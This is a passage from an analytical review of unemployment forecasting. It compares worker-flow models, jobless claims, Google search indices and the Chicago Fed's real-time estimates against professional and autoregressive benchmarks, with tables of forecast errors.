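| SPF, 1976–2006 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.05 |
| Greenbook, 1976–2006 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 1.10 |
| ARIMA, 1976–2011 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| SPF, 2007–12 | 0.94 | 1.26 | 1.25 | 1.26 | 1.23 |

Before 2007 the flow model had a large and significant lead over professional forecasters in the current quarter, but none from two quarters ahead. From 2007 to 2012 it was only slightly better in the current quarter and clearly worse for later quarters. Barnichon and Nekarda give two main reasons. Many people left the labour force, which the equation ignores, and more of the newly unemployed reported having been out of work for over five weeks, which distorted the estimate of f. A version with separate flows into and out of the labour force did better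 in the current quarter, with an error 24% below the survey's, but it did not do better two or more quarters ahead.

The gains over the ARIMA model look more durable, partly because that benchmark is weak. In *Lessons for Forecasting Unemployment in the United States*, Meyer and Tasci (2015) tested an autoregression with six monthly lags, or AR(6), over almost the same months. Its errors were 12 to 18% smaller than those Barnichon and Nekarda reported for the ARIMA model. The flow model's advantage over the AR(6) was 19% in the current quarter, 8% four quarters ahead and 1% eight quarters ahead.

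In Barnichon and Nekarda's fluctuation test, the flow model's lead over the ARIMA model was largest around deep recessions. But Meyer and Tasci's plots show that the flow model was poor at forecasting unemployment as recessions began. It predicted almost no change at the start of the 1990 and 2007 recessions and missed the 1981–82 rise entirely, though it did predict the early increases in 1980 and 2001. The model usually can't predict a jump in job losses, but it can respond to one sooner than an autoregression can.

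The flow model and the professionals made different errors, so combining their forecasts improved accuracy. A weighted average of the flow model, the SPF and the ARIMA model had an RMSE about a third lower than the SPF's in the current quarter and about 15% lower one quarter ahead. Barnichon and Nekarda estimated the weights using only the data available at each date.

### How much of the gain comes from jobless claims

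A claim is an application for unemployment insurance, so new claims measure layoffs almost as they happen. The US government publishes them weekly, and later revisions are small. Barnichon and Nekarda compared 39 months of original and revised data and found differences of at most about 3%.

Meyer and Tasci tested what each predictor contributed by removing claims and vacancies from a linear vector autoregression that also contained worker flows and past unemployment. The table gives RMSE ratios relative to the AR(6) for 1976 to 2010. The last row shows a threshold autoregression, which uses only past unemployment.

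| Predictors | Current quarter | 1 quarter ahead | 2 quarters | 4 quarters | 8 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flows, claims and vacancies | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Flows and claims | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Flows and vacancies | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.06 |
| Flows only | 1.04 | 1.05 | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.12 |
| Threshold autoregression | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.02 | 1.22 |

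Claims account for most of the improvement. Without claims and vacancies, the model with worker flows is slightly less accurate than the AR(6) at every horizon. That comparison favors the AR a little, because the AR used six lags and all the data since 1948, while the model with flows used two monthly lags and 15 years of data. Barnichon and Nekarda also report that their own model, without claims or vacancies, had a current-quarter error almost 20% below the Greenbook's.

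Meyer and Tasci conclude that it matters little how a forecaster uses worker flows, as long as the forecaster uses them. Their results don't establish this, because every version of the model included flows. They would have needed to compare the full model with an AR(6) that included claims but no flows. If the AR(6) with claims had done as well, the flows would have been unnecessary.

The gains were also larger before the Great Recession. In forecasts made before 2006, the full model beat the AR(6) by about 22% at four quarters and 20% at eight. Adding the following five years reduced those gains to 10% and 3%.

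### A linear model with the same predictors

Barnichon and Nekarda attributed part of their success to the nonlinear flow equation. In their test, a linear vector autoregression using the same data had errors about a quarter larger. Meyer and Tasci, however, found the linear model slightly more accurate at every horizon.

The two teams' flow models performed almost identically, with RMSEs of 0.15 and 0.16 points in the current quarter and 1.06 points for both at four quarters. Their linear models differed more, with four-quarter RMSEs of 1.30 points for Barnichon and Nekarda's and 1.04 for Meyer and Tasci's. The disagreement therefore comes mainly from how each team built its linear model, and the apparent benefit of nonlinearity disappears when the flow model is compared with the better linear model.

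The flow equation is nonlinear because it multiplies f by u, but the nonlinearity matters only when both are far from normal. If f falls to 0.25 while unemployment is still at its earlier steady state of 6.25%, the exact equation and a linear approximation around that steady state both give a rise of 0.31 points. With the same f and unemployment at 10%, the exact equation gives a fall of 0.70 points and the approximation a fall of 0.89. Unemployment is rarely that high, so the approximation is usually close.

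This fits the earlier results for LGB+, in which jobless claims improved one-quarter forecasts almost entirely through the model's linear part. A linear model with claims seems to capture most of what a more flexible model can at short horizons in the US.

### Countries where workers change jobs less often

Slower flows should make the flow model useful at longer horizons. Suppose s and f were a tenth as large as in the example, so that f fell from 0.030 to 0.025 while s stayed at 0.002. The steady-state unemployment rate would still rise from 6.25% to 7.41%, but actual unemployment would reach only 6.28% after a month and 6.57% after a year. If the flows then stayed constant, a forecaster who knew them could predict a rise lasting several years.

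Barnichon and Garda (2016), in *Forecasting unemployment across countries*, tested this idea in six countries. In the US, unemployment takes about four months to close 90% of the gap to its steady state, but in Germany it takes almost three years. They compared the flow model with professional forecasts and with a linear vector autoregression that used the same leading indicators but no flows. The table gives the flow model's RMSE divided by that of each alternative, for forecasts from the 1990s to 2011.

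| Country | Linear model without flows, 1 quarter | Linear model without flows, 4 quarters | Professional forecasts, 4 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| France | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Spain | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| UK | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Japan | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.11 |
| US | 0.75 | 0.84 | 1.37 |

Four quarters ahead, the flow model was more accurate than professional forecasts in all four European countries but less accurate in the US and Japan. It reduced the error by 44% in Spain and 33% in Germany. Barnichon and Garda report these improvements as 80% and 50%, which is how much larger the professionals' errors were than the model's. The model's inputs for France and Germany were two quarters old because those countries published their surveys late, while professional forecasters could use monthly counts of registered unemployed people.

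However, only the German gain over the linear model is significant at four quarters, and the test covers fewer than 20 years. For each country, Barnichon and Garda chose the specification with the lowest average errors in the test. For Germany before 2005 and Japan before 2002, they pieced together quarterly flows from annual figures and from survey records that other researchers had compiled later, so forecasters in the 1990s did not have those series.

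The Spanish results also show that estimating more parameters can make forecasts worse. A simpler version that held s and f at their latest values had four-quarter errors 24% smaller than the full flow model. The full model's vector autoregression pulled its forecasts of the flows back towards their past averages, but the inflow rate had a strong trend.

### Internet searches for jobs

People who lose their jobs often start searching online before any official survey counts them. D'Amuri and Marcucci measured such searches by the share of US Google searches that contained the word "jobs", excluding searches for Steve Jobs. They averaged the weekly figures over the four weeks the household survey asks about, then added the index to linear time-series models.

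One study compared more than 500 models for forecasting unemployment, with and without an index of Google searches. When both used data from 2004 onwards, the best model with the index had a mean squared error 28% lower one month ahead than the best one without it, equivalent to a 15% lower RMSE. The reduction in RMSE grew to 23% at three months. Against competing models with data since 1967, the reductions were smaller, at 9% one month ahead and 12% three months ahead.

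These figures compare the models that performed best in the test, so they overstate what a forecaster choosing a model in advance could have achieved. The data ended in June 2011, and fitting the models required about four years of data, so the test could cover only about three and a half years, dominated by a single recession.

D'Amuri and Marcucci found the unrelated search term most correlated with past unemployment and put it in the same models. None of those models ranked among the best forecasters, which makes pure chance a less likely explanation for the Google index's performance. In state-level tests, the Google index appeared in about 70% of the top five models one month ahead and 62% two months ahead.

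The published version, *The predictive power of Google searches in forecasting US unemployment* (D'Amuri and Marcucci, 2017), added consumer and employer surveys and an index of policy uncertainty. Google-based models beat most of the alternatives, again by more at longer horizons, and also beat standard nonlinear models and models based on worker flows. Only employers' expectations, which are available over a longer period, did better at short horizons. Searches were especially useful at the start of the Great Recession, and their relative performance then levelled off.

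Tuhkuri (2015), in *Google Searches Predict Unemployment*, concluded more cautiously that Google data improved US forecasts only modestly, at short horizons and in some periods. The two sets of results are compatible if the searches helped mainly in 2008 and "longer" means three months rather than a year.

An index of search shares can also change for reasons unrelated to the labour market. If job searches stay constant while growth in other searches raises the total by 10%, the index falls by 9%. A coefficient estimated in 2008 may therefore be wrong once people use search engines differently, for instance if they look for work in an app instead. Employed people also look for jobs, and tend to do so more when the economy is strong.

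No published study seems to have tested a job-search index on its own through the pandemic. Researchers have more often combined searches with other data, which makes the searches' contribution hard to isolate. *Forecasting Unemployment in Russia Using Machine Learning Methods*, for example, combines search queries and news indices with economic indicators and accounts for data revisions.

In the Russian test, recurrent neural networks had an average absolute error of 0.12 percentage points one month ahead, and a form of gradient boosting had an error of 0.14. The networks' error was 65% smaller than that of a structural model of unemployment, which implies that the structural model missed by about a third of a point on average. That is large for such a persistent series. A no-change forecast of US unemployment missed by only 0.11 points on average from 1990 to 2019. Russian unemployment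 may behave differently, but without a random walk or an autoregressive model for comparison, the 65% gain is weak evidence for either the networks or the search data.

### The Chicago Fed's real-time estimates

Jobless claims and internet searches can help estimate a month's unemployment rate before its publication, but worker flows can't, because they come from the same survey as the rate. The Chicago Fed (2025) launched an estimate based on this idea on 23 September 2025, three months after describing a weekly version in *Blending Traditional and Alternative Labor Market Data with CHURN* (2025). The new estimate appears twice a month, first 7 to 10 days before the official unemployment report and again one or two days before it. The survey week is over by then, so the estimate covers the recent past rather than the future.

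*The Chicago Fed Labor Market Indicators* (Brave, Henken and colleagues, 2026) starts with 13 series, including jobless claims, Google searches about unemployment, online job postings, household surveys and the Bloomberg consensus of professional forecasts. Partial least squares condenses them into two weighted averages, chosen for how closely they move with the job-finding and job-loss rates. An ordinary factor model chooses its averages without using those rates.

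The two estimated flow rates give a steady-state unemployment rate, s/(s + f). A linear regression uses the change in this rate to forecast the change in the official unemployment rate. A Bayesian prior pulls the regression's coefficients towards zero, which pulls the forecast towards no change.

Brave and colleagues tested the method on the months from January 2018 to March 2026, leaving out the last quarter of 2025. The table gives errors in percentage points.

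| Forecast | Average absolute error | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago Fed model, revised data | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| Chicago Fed model, original data where available | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| Revised data, without the Bloomberg consensus | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| Revised data, also without claims and job-turnover data | 0.27 | 0.98 |
| Bloomberg consensus | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Random walk | 0.30 | 1.13 |

With original data, the Chicago Fed model's RMSE was 72% lower than the random walk's, but nearly all of this gain comes from the pandemic. Over the 96 test months, the random walk's squared errors add up to about 123, and April 2020 accounts for 108 of that. The Chicago Fed model's total is about 9, so it can't have missed April by much more than 3 points, compared with 10.4 for the random walk. This advantage was real, because millions of people had already filed claims before the April unemployment rate came out.

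The improvement is smaller without April 2020. The random walk's average absolute error would be about 0.19 points and the model's between 0.12 and 0.15, though the remaining months still include the rest of 2020. Brave and colleagues found that the model was significantly better than the consensus and the random walk for just under two years around the pandemic, and about equally accurate in normal times. If their fluctuation test used the same 24-month window as their charts of average errors, one very successful month could have produced a lead that long.

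They also mark the overall RMSE gain as significant at the 5% level, which is hard to reconcile with April 2020's large influence on the result. An ordinary Diebold-Mariano statistic calculated from these totals would be only about 1.1.

One version of the model helps show whether search data remained useful through the pandemic. It excluded the consensus forecast, claims and job-turnover data but kept Google searches, job postings and several surveys. Its RMSE was 13% below the random walk's but 36% above the consensus. The new data sources contained some information, but most of the model's accuracy came from claims and other traditional series. The test can't show how much the Google searches alone contributed.

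Some hindsight also remains in the test. The Chicago Fed chose the 13 series after seeing which ones had been useful, including during the pandemic. Most of the less influential series begin only in late 2020 or early 2021, so forecasts from 2018 and 2019 had to rely on those with longer histories.

### The missing survey of October 2025

A week after the Chicago Fed launched its estimate, the US government shut down. The Bureau of Labor Statistics did not conduct the household survey for October 2025, so no official unemployment rate exists for that month. According to investingLive's *Chicago Fed unemployment tracker 4.44% vs 4.46% prior* (2025), the Chicago Fed estimated unemployment at 4.46% in October and 4.44% in November. It adjusted its method for November because the October figures were missing.

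The gap removes two inputs from an AR in changes, the changes from September to October and from October to November. The flow model also loses two months of flows, because each calculation needs the number of unemployed people in two consecutive months. Claims and searches don't depend on the household survey, so a forecaster can still use them to estimate what happened after September.

Such an estimate is less certain than usual because it covers two months instead of one. If a model's monthly errors are independent and typically 0.15 percentage points, adding two estimated changes to September's rate gives a typical error of 0.21 points.

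The official rate for November is now 4.5%, close to the Chicago Fed's 4.44%. September's rate was 4.4%, so a no-change forecast would have been about as accurate. There is no official October rate to compare with the October estimate. Brave and colleagues excluded the last quarter of 2025, when an alternative to the official rate was most needed.

### From the current month to the year ahead

An accurate estimate of the current unemployment rate improves a long-range forecast only a little. If unemployment were a random walk with equally large monthly shocks, knowing the current month's rate before publication would remove one of the 13 shocks in a forecast of the rate a year later and lower the RMSE by 4%.

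Meyer and Tasci's results show a similar decline in practice. Their second flow model, which linked job finding and job losses to output and slow-moving trends, forecast poorly at short horizons because output data arrive late. They replaced its flow estimates for the current quarter with those from the model that used claims, and kept the rest of its forecasting method. The table gives RMSE ratios against the AR(6).

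| Version | Current quarter | 1 quarter ahead | 2 quarters | 4 quarters | 8 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend model | 0.98 | 1.05 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Trend model with better current flows | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Reduction in RMSE | 17% | 20% | 8% | 3% | 0% |

The better starting point reduced the forecast error by about a fifth one quarter ahead, but by only 3% after a year and not at all after two years. The trend model's remaining advantage at four quarters came from its estimates of where the worker flows would settle. The model predicted recoveries particularly well, when unemployment was far above its long-run level.

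Claims also measure only layoffs, so they miss increases in unemployment that occur because employers hire fewer people. This matters more at longer horizons. In the example with the job-loss rate s fixed at 0.02, the steady state still rose by more than a point. Similarly, US unemployment rose from 3.4% in April 2023 to 4.3% in January 2026 while initial claims stayed low. Brave and colleagues attribute almost 80% of the increase in their steady-state rate to lower job finding.

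The rise in unemployment averaged less than 0.03 percentage points a month, so a no-change forecast was hard to beat one month ahead. Over a year, the rise added up to about a third of a percentage point. A flow model, which uses job-finding rates, might have predicted part of that rise when a model using only jobless claims could not, but the published tests of the flow model end in 2012 or earlier.
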